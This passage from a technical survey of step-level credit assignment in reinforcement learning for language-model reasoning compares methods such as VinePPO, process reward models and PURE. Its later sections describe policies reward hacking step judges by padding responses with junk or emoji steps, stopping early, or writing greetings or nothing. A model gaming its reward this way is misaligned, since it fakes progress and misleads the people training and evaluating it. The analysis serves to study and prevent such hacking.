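Returning to a partial solution can introduce a further error. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache. Feeding the text back in makes the model recompute these results, and slight rounding differences can change the continuation. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured the effect on token credits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four continuations for each estimate. Credits from re-fed text disagreed with credits from the saved cache in 33.8 per cent of cases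 and had the opposite sign in 3.9 per cent. Two runs from the same saved cache disagreed in 15.1 per cent of cases and had opposite signs in 1.1 per cent.

Zhang concludes that studies should report which kind of restart they use and how much repeated runs differ. For methods like VinePPO, which average over random continuations, the added error is probably small compared with the sampling noise. It matters more when measuring the effect of a single token in a specific response.

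The computation required is a more serious limitation. If the five steps of the divisor solution are equally long, sampling nine continuations from each of the four boundaries between them generates 18 times as many tokens as the solution contains. Valuing larger units or arranging continuations in a tree reduces this computation.

### Progress under a different policy

VinePPO makes the credit for each step less noisy without changing its average. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, set out to change the average as well. They observe that adding a step's advantage under the current policy to an outcome reward achieves nothing new, because the outcome reward already gives each step that advantage on average. The update only gets larger. They therefore measure progress under a second policy, the prover, and score each step by

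$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the chance that the policy in training, $\pi$, succeeds if it continues after step $a$. $A^\mu$ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this bonus.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Whatever the step, a very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds, so the bonus is near zero in both cases. A convenient family of provers makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the gain that such provers would give to a good idea in two problems.

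| Prover | Idea raises $p$ from 0.40 to 0.80 | Idea raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Best of 4 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | +0.49 |
| Best of 256 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

A moderately strong prover makes the idea much easier to detect on the hard problem, but any extra strength obscures it on the easier one. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's advantages vary across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good. A prover can therefore help even if it is weaker than the policy.

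Sampling from the prover during training would take too much compute, so they trained a verifier to predict its advantages. This reintroduces a trained judge, but its training labels can be produced just by checking final answers. In reinforcement learning on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the combined score improved accuracy by more than 7 per cent over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, even though the policies it was helping to train soon surpassed it.

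The trained policies were also more likely to find a right answer within a given number of attempts, up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the smaller model did worse after outcome-only training than it had after supervised fine-tuning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because the bonus reinforces a promising step even when the rest of the response fails.

The bonus can mislead if a step helps the prover but not the policy. For example, a compact substitution might help a prover that handles algebra well but leave a policy that doesn't unable to finish the problem. Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success, rather than the chance itself, is also important. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success directly, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could succeed from there.

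### The probability of the known answer

During training the correct answer is already on file, so a program can append it to a partial solution and read off the probability the policy gives it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, use this probability in place of sampled continuations. If $y^*$ is the correct answer to problem $x$ and $z_{\le k}$ is the reasoning up to the end of chunk $k$, the confidence and its change are

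$$C_k=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k}),\qquad \Delta C_k=C_k-C_{k-1}.$$

The advantage of chunk $k$ is the response's reward minus the group mean, plus $1.2\,\Delta C_k$.

The method finds the positions where the policy's next-token probabilities had the highest entropy, about the top 5 per cent, and spaces the cuts so that each chunk contains about four of these positions. In the researchers' test on MATH, these cuts led to faster learning and higher accuracy than cutting each response into six equal parts.

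The confidence $C_k$ is the probability that the policy gives the right answer if it has to answer immediately, whereas the value of a partial solution is the probability that it does so if it can keep reasoning first. The next table shows the difference for a correct solution to the divisor problem, using invented probabilities.

| Step | Chance of success if it continues | Probability of 12 if it answers now | Gain in chance of success | $\Delta C$ |
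|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| 1. Restates the question | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the key idea | 0.80 | 0.15 | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| 3. Factorises 60 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 4. Counts 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 divisors | 0.98 | 0.96 | +0.18 | +0.84 |

Sampling gives most of the credit to the idea, while the confidence signal gives nearly all of it to the final count, because the idea alone doesn't give the number. Confidence can also rise for a bad reason. Guessing that half of the 24 divisors are multiples of 6 immediately makes the probability of 12 much higher, so the guess gets about as much credit as the valid count. Sampling also rewards this guess.

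Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained on MATH and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| GRPO with a trained step judge | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6 | 52.3 |

GRPO-VPS also shortened responses by 11 per cent for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger. The accuracy gains are modest, and on AIME24 the smaller model scored 15.0 per cent, compared with 18.3 with plain GRPO. The method still needs the outcome reward, as accuracy in a test on MATH was 72.0 per cent with both signals, 68.8 with the outcome reward alone and 50.1 with the confidence signal alone.

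The researchers also compared the sign of $\Delta C_k$ with PRM800K's human labels, leaving out neutral steps. For five models, the F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores are weaker support than they seem, because if 60 per cent of the non-neutral steps were correct, a rule that called every step correct would also have an F1 score of 0.75 for correct steps.

### Counting only new highs

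A response can lower the probability of the right answer and then raise it again. A reward for every rise would pay for the recovery, so the policy could profit from creating a problem and solving it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid this by crediting only rises above the previous best. Their signal, stepwise marginal information gain (MIG), uses $\ell_k$, the average log-probability of the known answer's tokens after step $k$:

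$$g_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big).$$

Suppose the answer is a single token whose probability goes from 0.10 to 0.15, falls to 0.05 and then rises to 0.30. The first rise gets a reward of $\log(0.15/0.10)=0.41$ and the fall gets none. The last rise gets $\log(0.30/0.15)=0.69$, because only the part above the previous high of 0.15 counts. The rewards add up to 1.10, the log of the ratio of the highest probability to the starting one. Rewarding every rise in full would have given 2.20.

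The method adds these gains into one score for the response and normalises it within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. All reasoning tokens in the response share the result, so the method uses steps to compare responses but gives every step in a response the same credit. In the failed divisor solution, the slip in step 4 lowers the probability of 12 but not the score, and steps 2 and 4 get the same advantage. Separate terms reward the right answer and the required format, and another trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses.

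On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 83.2 per cent with the full method and 81.0 with GRPO. On MATH, the figures were 60.5 and 58.0. In a second experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on general data and averaged accuracy over four text benchmarks:

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards | 63.9 |
| MIG and format rewards | 63.0 |
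| Answer, format and MIG rewards | 64.9 |
| The same, plus imitation of correct responses | 65.1 |
| The same as the third row, but with the gains credited to individual steps | 64.4 |

MIG alone did worse than the answer reward, and adding it to the answer reward improved the result by one point. Crediting the gains to individual steps did slightly worse than spreading them over the whole response. All these results come from single runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. MIG added only about 7 per cent to training time in a test with the same model.

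Ignoring falls creates a new incentive to guess. Say the policy gives 12 a probability of 0.10, then samples a guess from its own probabilities and writes it down. If it guesses 12, the probability of 12 rises to 0.90. If it guesses anything else, the probability of 12 falls to 0.01. Under GRPO-VPS, the guess earns +0.80 a tenth of the time and −0.09 otherwise, an average of roughly zero. Under MIG, it earns 2.20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of +0.22. A response that lists many candidate answers could therefore score well under MIG, although the answer reward limits the benefit.

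Logarithms also give great weight to changes in tiny probabilities, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns as much credit as a rise from 0.1 to 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the known answer more probable.

### How much each token affects the answer

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, keep GRPO's advantage for the response but divide it unequally among the tokens. They replace one token at a time with a meaningless padding token and measure how much the policy's prediction of its own final answer changes:

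$$I_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big).$$

$P$ and $P^{(t)}$ are the answer probabilities before and after the replacement, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two are identical. A version that needs less computation adds a little random noise to the numerical representations of all the tokens and estimates each token's influence from one backward pass through the network.

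The method then rescales the influences within each response to run from 0 to 1, giving $\hat I_t$, and turns them into weights:

$$\omega_t=\begin{cases}\hat I_t/\tau & \text{if }\hat I_t<\tau\\[2pt] 1+\beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.4$ and $\beta=2$, a token with influence 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25 and the most influential token gets 3. A final rescaling makes the weights average 1. Each token's advantage is its weight times the GRPO advantage, so the response's total advantage stays the same.

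Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3 across the benchmark results with GRPO, 53.2 with the faster version and 53.7 with token replacement. Random weights gave 51.1, so unequal weighting doesn't help unless the weights are informative. The policy update took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO's with the faster version and 4.2 times as long with token replacement. The results depend heavily on the threshold $\tau$. On MATH500, the faster version scored 78.1 with $\tau=0.3$ but 74.2 with $\tau=0.7$, below GRPO's 75.8. Training became unstable when the method only boosted influential tokens and suppressed none.

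Because the weights are never negative, they can't correct an advantage with the wrong sign. In the failed divisor solution, every token still gets a penalty, and if the insight in step 2 strongly affects the answer, its penalty grows. The replacement test also leaves later text in place, so once step 4 has stated a count, hiding a token in step 2 may hardly change the predicted answer, even if the whole solution was based on the insight in that step.

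Li and colleagues tested their influence scores by replacing a token with the policy's second choice, letting the policy finish the solution again and recording whether the answer became wrong. The scores were considerably better than entropy at identifying critical tokens, those whose replacement made the answer wrong. But the test used only responses that were originally correct, where an influential token usually deserves a positive advantage. It did not measure how well the method assigns blame in failed responses, where a token can be influential because it was the mistake or because it was the best idea in the solution.

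## How step rewards enter the GRPO update

A trained judge or a batch of sampled continuations gives one score per step, but the GRPO update needs an advantage for every token. To convert step scores into token advantages, a developer must choose how to normalise the scores, whether a token's credit includes the scores of later steps, and how much weight to give the final answer.

### DeepSeekMath's process supervision

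*DeepSeekMath* also proposed a step-level version of GRPO called process supervision. A process reward model scores every step of every response in the group. The algorithm pools all these step scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response:

$$\tilde r_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf R)},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j\ge \mathrm{step}(t)}\tilde r_{i,j}$$

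Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, $\mathbf R$ is the set of all step scores in the group, and $\mathrm{step}(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$. The clipped objective stays the same.

Suppose the mean step score in a group is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.30. With invented scores from a judge of correctness, the failed divisor solution gets these advantages:

| Step | Judge's score | Normalised score | Advantage |
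|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.85 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 2. Finds the key idea | 0.85 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| 3. Factorises 60 | 0.85 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 4. Miscounts the divisors | 0.10 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| 5. Gives 6 as the answer | 0.10 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The judge scores step 2 above average, but its tokens still get −3.0 because two bad steps follow. This reward-to-go rule, like an answer-only reward, penalizes a good step for a later mistake in the same response.

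DeepSeek compared the two versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and process supervision did better on both benchmarks. The paper shows this in training curves but doesn't state the size of the gain. Both versions used trained reward models, so the result doesn't show that step scores are better than an exact answer check. The responses were also probably short, which would have limited a problem that grows with the number of steps.

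### Why the number of steps matters

Suppose every step in a response has a normalised score of +0.5. The first token's advantage is the sum of the step scores, so a response with three steps gives it 1.5. If the policy splits the same argument into six steps, the first token gets 3.0, although the reasoning is no better. At −0.5 per step, the advantages are −1.5 and −3.0, so the shorter version gets the smaller penalty. Summing therefore encourages the policy to split or pad responses that score well and to end responses early if they score badly. If a line break marks a new step, adding line breaks may be enough to raise the advantage of a response that scores well.

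Group normalisation reduces this effect without removing it. If a group has two responses of three steps each, and one scores 0.9 on every step while the other scores 0.5, their first tokens get advantages of +3 and −3. Splitting the better response into six steps raises the group mean and lowers each of its normalised scores from 1 to 0.71, but its first token's advantage still rises to 4.24.

The length problem arises because DeepSeek trained its judge on labels like Math-Shepherd's, which estimate the chance of success after each step. Summing the scores therefore counts the same chance again at every step. If each score were instead the change in that chance, as in VinePPO, the sum (without centring) would not depend on how many steps the policy split its solution into.

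Summing also makes the credit for early tokens noisier. Normalised step scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the group. If the scores in a 25-step response varied independently, the first token's advantage would have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 1 for the last step. Scores within a response are probably positively correlated, which would make the difference larger. The openings of long responses can therefore dominate a batch's update.

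*PRPO* (2026) warns that when training uses process scores alone, low scores on early tokens can push the policy towards truncated responses. To prevent this, it normalises the step scores and then shifts them so that their distribution lines up with the answer-based advantages. With eight rollouts per problem, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 from 61.2 per cent with GRPO to 64.4 per cent.

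### PASS and its three repairs

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies the dependence on length as one of three faults in the usual way of adding step scores to GRPO. Its method, PASS, processes the scores before they enter the clipped objective and works with any source that scores each step numerically.

Many systems add the step scores, the answer reward and a formatting reward together before normalising. The reward that varies most within the group then dominates the advantages. If every answer in the group is wrong, only the smaller rewards vary, and normalisation magnifies those differences, as with the brevity bonus described earlier.

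Giving the step scores a smaller weight doesn't reduce their effect on the advantage if they are the only part of the reward that varies. Multiplying them by 0.001 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.001, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) demonstrates this for language-model agents that receive a small reward for predictions at each step, and reports advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. A normalised value among $N$ numbers never exceeds $\sqrt{N-1}$, so ordinary GRPO with eight responses can't produce an advantage above 2.6. This system normalised over about 200 individual steps, which raises the limit to 14.

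PASS normalises the three kinds of reward separately within each group before combining them. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) similarly adds a process advantage, normalised over all the steps in the group, to the usual outcome advantage. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a video model on seven rewards, gives another reason to normalise rewards separately. Otherwise, different combinations of rewards can end up with the same advantage.

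Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and the average step scores differ by only 0.01. If the two rewards were added before normalisation, that difference would hardly matter. After separate normalisation, the step scores have the same spread as the answer rewards, even if the differences between the judge's scores are meaningless.

A single decision in the reasoning can run over several lines, but a judge may score every line and some signals score every token. Neighbouring pieces of the same decision then get different credit for no good reason. PASS groups pieces with similar scores into chunks and gives everything in a chunk the same credit. In the table above, the scores of 0.85 and 0.10 would put steps 1 to 3 in one chunk and steps 4 and 5 in another, which is the division that worked well in the first section.

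Sharing credit within a chunk can reduce the noise in the judge's scores, by half if the chunk averages four scores with independent errors. But the chunk boundaries also depend on those scores. If the judge misses the slip in step 4, there is no boundary before it, and the slip gets the same credit as the insight. The boundaries also depend on what the judge measures. A judge that scores the chance of reaching the right answer would separate the restatement (0.40) from the key idea (0.80), while one that scores correctness would put them in the same chunk.

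PASS replaces the sum over later steps with an average, so the response whose steps each score +0.5 gets +0.5 whether it has three steps or six. Averaging also reduces noise. In the example with 25 independent scores, the standard deviation for the first token falls from 5 to 0.2.

However, averaging makes a fatal mistake count for less in a long response. One step at −2 among steps at +0.5 brings the average down to 0 in a five-step response, but only to 0.4 in a 25-step one. *Stop Summation* (2025) avoids this dilution by using the minimum step score instead. Dividing a sum by a length also doesn't change its sign, so an average that includes later steps still penalizes step 2 of the divisor solution for the mistake in step 4.

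Wang, Tian and colleagues tested PASS on mathematics problems, where a trained judge scored the steps, and on questions that require combining several facts, where the step signal came from on-policy distillation. This method compares the policy's token probabilities with a teacher model's on text the policy has written. They also tried two ways of normalising within the group. PASS improved first-attempt accuracy over the corresponding GRPO baseline in every setting. Gains with such different signals suggest that the faults lie partly in how GRPO handles step scores, not just in one judge's errors. Comparing the full method with GRPO doesn't show how much each repair contributes.

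### Combining step scores with the answer

The next table applies several ways of combining the two signals to an invented group of four responses. Response B reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, and response C's reasoning is sound until an error near the end.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Average step score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
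| *Advantage:* | | | | |
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum (0.2 answer, 0.8 steps) | +1.25 | +0.07 | +0.22 | −1.54 |
| Normalised separately, then added | +2.10 | +0.63 | −0.27 | −2.46 |
| Reasoning score counts only if the answer is right | +1.22 | +0.75 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Step scores select two of the four | +1.00 | Dropped | Dropped | −1.00 |

All of these versions give every token in a response the same advantage, so they don't separate a good step from a bad one.

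The simplest way to combine step scores with the outcome reward is a weighted sum, as in the earlier experiment with graph-based problems. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, uses the average of a judge's step scores as the process part. If the judge's score for the last step disagrees with the actual outcome, the outcome replaces it. With a weight of 0.8 on the step scores, the wrong response C gets a higher advantage than the correct response B. The developer may want this if the judge is accurate, but if the judge missed an error in C, training reinforces a wrong answer.

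*BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies the same sum to individual tokens, so each token's reward combines the correctness of the answer with the correctness of the step containing that token. On mathematics problems, it sets the step score to zero for every step after the first error. Step 5 of the divisor solution therefore gets a step score of zero.

### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, let the reasoning score count only if the answer passes. For programming problems, the total reward is

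$$R_i=R_i^f+R_i^o+R_i^oR_i^t.$$

$R_i^f$ is 1 for the required format and 0 otherwise, $R_i^o$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and $R_i^t$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning as a whole. Among responses in the right format, a wrong answer can therefore never outscore a right one. Errors in judging the reasoning of failed programs have no effect. However, a nearly correct program gets the same reward as a nonsensical one, as responses C and D do in the table.

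The reasoning score comes from a reward model. For each problem, a language model wrote a line of reasoning, then an improved version and a deliberately worse one. The reward model learned to rank pairs of these versions.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with this reward. Its average score across several programming benchmarks was 57.4, compared with 54.9 for GRPO with answer and format rewards and 50.4 before training. The difference was large on LiveCodeBench's easy problems (68.3 compared with 58.5) and medium problems (20.8 compared with 15.1), but both methods scored 9.7 on the hard ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the average rose from 48.0 to 51.5. The MATH500 score stayed at 83.0, and the gain on AIME24 was two problems out of 30.

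Fan and colleagues also tried multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests that a program passed. Over the first 500 training steps, this consistently did worse on LiveCodeBench than the all-or-nothing condition. They attribute the difference to the policy exploiting unreliable scores for faulty programs.

Unlike plain GRPO, the method can learn from a group in which every answer is right, because the reasoning scores still differ. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, but normalisation magnifies the differences here too. Four correct responses with reasoning scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The judge may not be accurate enough to make such fine distinctions. On the researchers' own benchmark of 187 pairs of good and bad reasoning about programming problems, it chose the better one 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give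 50. On the existing RewardBench tests, it scored 89 per cent on code and 99.8 per cent on mathematics.

*PAPO* (2026) combines this condition with separate normalisation. It normalises the answer rewards over the whole group and the process scores over the correct responses only, then adds the two. In the group of four, A gets +2, B gets 0, and C and D get −1. When most answers are right, a correct response can get a negative advantage. If three of four responses are correct, with process scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their advantages are +1.80, +0.58 and −0.65. Scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 would give the same advantages, so the method depends on the judge ranking correct responses reliably.

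### Using step scores to select responses

Step scores can also influence training without becoming rewards. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, propose a filter called PROF, which generates more responses than it needs and uses a process reward model to decide which to keep. In the main experiments it works like this:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong.
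2. The judge scores every step, and the filter averages the scores for each response.
3. The filter keeps four responses, as close as possible to two right and two wrong.
4. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, one version keeps those with the lowest averages and another chooses at random.
5. GRPO updates the policy on the four kept responses, using only their answer rewards.

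The filter also applies a large penalty to correct responses with only one step or with 30 or more, so it normally discards them.

If two right and two wrong responses remain after filtering, their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the scale of the judge's scores. A small difference between scores can change which responses remain, but normalisation can't turn it into a large advantage. If the group contained worse failures, the filter would probably drop the failed divisor solution, so its good second step would be neither penalised nor credited. The filter changes the average update because it favours certain responses and evens out the numbers of right and wrong answers.

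Ye and colleagues tested the filter on 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude labelled 26.3 per cent of the correct responses as having flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lowest step averages removed 65.9 per cent of the flawed ones. Random selection would have removed 50 per cent, so the filter is fairly weak. It reduces the flawed share to about 18 per cent but also discards about 44 per cent of the sound responses.

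They then compared PROF with GRPO and with a weighted sum that adds 0.8 times the average step score to the answer reward. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, judge filters right answers only | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
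| PROF, judge filters right and wrong answers | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

The weighted sum did worse than GRPO with all three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy's entropy fell quickly towards zero and its responses became long and repetitive. The reward used an average rather than a sum, which removes the automatic gain from extra steps, but a policy can still raise its average by adding easy steps. For example, the failed divisor solution averages 0.55, and five more restatements at 0.85 each would raise that to 0.70.

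For the 7-billion-parameter policy, how the scores were used mattered more than which judge produced them. With the same judge, filtering both right and wrong answers gave 4.4 points more than the weighted sum. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter judge with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one lowered PROF's result by only 1.2 points, to 50.5 per cent. How the filter combined step scores also made little difference. Ranking responses by their average gave 51.7 per cent, by their minimum 50.9 and by their sum 50.6.

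PROF had an advantage in the main comparison because it generated eight responses per problem and GRPO generated four. Ye and colleagues also compared them at equal estimated compute, counting generation, training and the judge, and PROF still improved more. Dropping responses at random was only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from the judge. The reasoning improved less clearly than the accuracy. Claude found flaws in 6 per cent of correct test responses after PROF and 8 per cent after GRPO.

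Filtering wrong responses is riskier than filtering correct ones. With Llama, whose responses differ from the Qwen text the judge was trained on, filtering wrong responses reduced accuracy below GRPO's. Ye and colleagues note that wrong responses often contain several correct steps, which raise their average scores and make the ranking less informative.

Stronger selection also eventually lowers accuracy. As the number of generated responses increased from 4 to 16, with four kept each time, accuracy first rose and then fell. In the version that used the judge only on correct answers, the decline began later, after 12. Selecting the highest-rated responses from a larger pool favours those the judge overrates, so filtering reduces but does not eliminate the pressure to exploit the judge.

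## Reward hacking of step scores and its remedies

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task. Trained step judges are especially vulnerable to it because training reinforces the steps they overrate along with the good ones. They also score every step, whereas an answer check scores a response only once, and the policy controls how many steps there are.

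Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, explain why overrated steps matter so much. If training maximises the score $r$ of the next step $y$, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model writes a flawed step one time in a thousand, and the judge scores that step 0.9 and everything else 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes the flawed step 75 per cent of the time. If the judge instead underrates a valid step, the policy can usually use another valid one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives steer the policy towards bad reasoning, while false negatives mainly slow its learning. Their proof covers only selecting one response from many, and the pattern may not hold in every training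 run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GSM8K in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

Judges often overrate wrong steps. On PRMBench, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 69 per cent of them. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, since 73 per cent of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. They train the judge to rank a right step above a wrong one that follows the same text. Many of the "wrong" steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. This training reduced the share of accepted wrong steps to 47 per cent, which still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

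### Repeated steps

A policy can exploit a judge's step scores even when the judge doesn't overrate any step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by PPO on a reward for the right answer plus the sum of a judge's step scores. The responses filled up with steps containing only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the judge sensibly scored the real steps higher, at 0.93 to 0.98, than the junk steps, at 0.12 to 0.20. But the junk scores were still positive, so every extra step raised the reward, and the total reached 146. A right answer added 5, about as much as 40 junk steps.

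Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to bound the total. If $r_k$ is the judge's score for step $k$ of $K$, the Clip rule replaces it with

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\,0),$$

so a step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ earns nothing and a worse step costs something. The Delta rule replaces it with $r_k-r_{k+1}$. The last step gets no step reward, because the answer check covers it, and the one before it keeps its own score. The rewards from step $k$ onwards then add up to $r_k$, whatever the policy writes afterwards. Delta therefore also stops a later mistake from reducing the step-based credit of an earlier good step, which DeepSeekMath's sum does not.

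| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2 |
| With normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7 |
| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4 |
| With Clip | 30.3 |
| With Delta | 30.7 |
| With both | 31.4 |

Normalising the step scores, as DeepSeekMath does, only postponed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but for this model the two together beat the answer-only reward by less than one point.

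### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* identifies the sum itself as the main cause of the problem. Its method, PURE, takes the value of a response to be its lowest step score, which is how people often use step judges to choose among finished solutions. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, step $t$ gets the return

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

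In practice PURE uses a smooth version. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then adds the results from step $t$ onwards as usual:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the worst score survives. Training used $T=0.1$.

The next table applies these rules to the judge's scores for a response from training. The first three steps are preliminary thinking and the other six attempt the solution. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong. The table shows the credits before training subtracts a baseline.

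| Step | Judge's score | Sum | Exact minimum | Smooth minimum, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

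Summing the step scores strongly reinforces the thinking and penalizes the whole attempted solution, including its two good steps. A response that stopped after step 3 would have received 2.71, more than the complete one, so the policy learned to write preliminary thinking and leave the problem unsolved. Taking the minimum penalizes every step up to the worst one, so it reinforces nothing in this failed response. This is much closer to an answer-only penalty than to step-level credit.

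The researchers trained on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem, and used a judge they had trained on PRM800K. Under the sum, training collapsed by step 25, even when some problems also had an answer check. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Under the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the same benchmarks, in per cent.

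| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Minimum rule only | Minimum rule, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The minimum rule alone roughly matched answer checking, and on MATH500 the runs with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. Adding known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems gave the best result with all three models. Nearly all of the 53.3 result's five-point lead over answer checking comes from nine problems on AMC23, a 40-problem test, and the lead averages 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are spread more evenly and are better evidence. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the results for all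 the methods.

These runs compared each response with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation. A GRPO version performed similarly for the first 150 steps.

### What the minimum rule leaves open

Every run that used the judge alone eventually led to reward hacking, even with the minimum rule. In the run that *Stop Summation* describes, the step reward rose at about training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line does not depend on whether a solution follows.

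The researchers also saw responses collapse into a single very long step because of how they had calculated the baseline. They had subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every remaining step, so of two responses with the same total reward, the one with more steps received a lower advantage. Calculating the baseline per token removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

The near-empty responses are harder to prevent, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The next table shows the total step reward under each rule for several responses to the divisor problem. It uses the judge's scores from the last section (0.85 for good steps and 0.10 for bad ones) and a Clip threshold of 0.8.

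| Response | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
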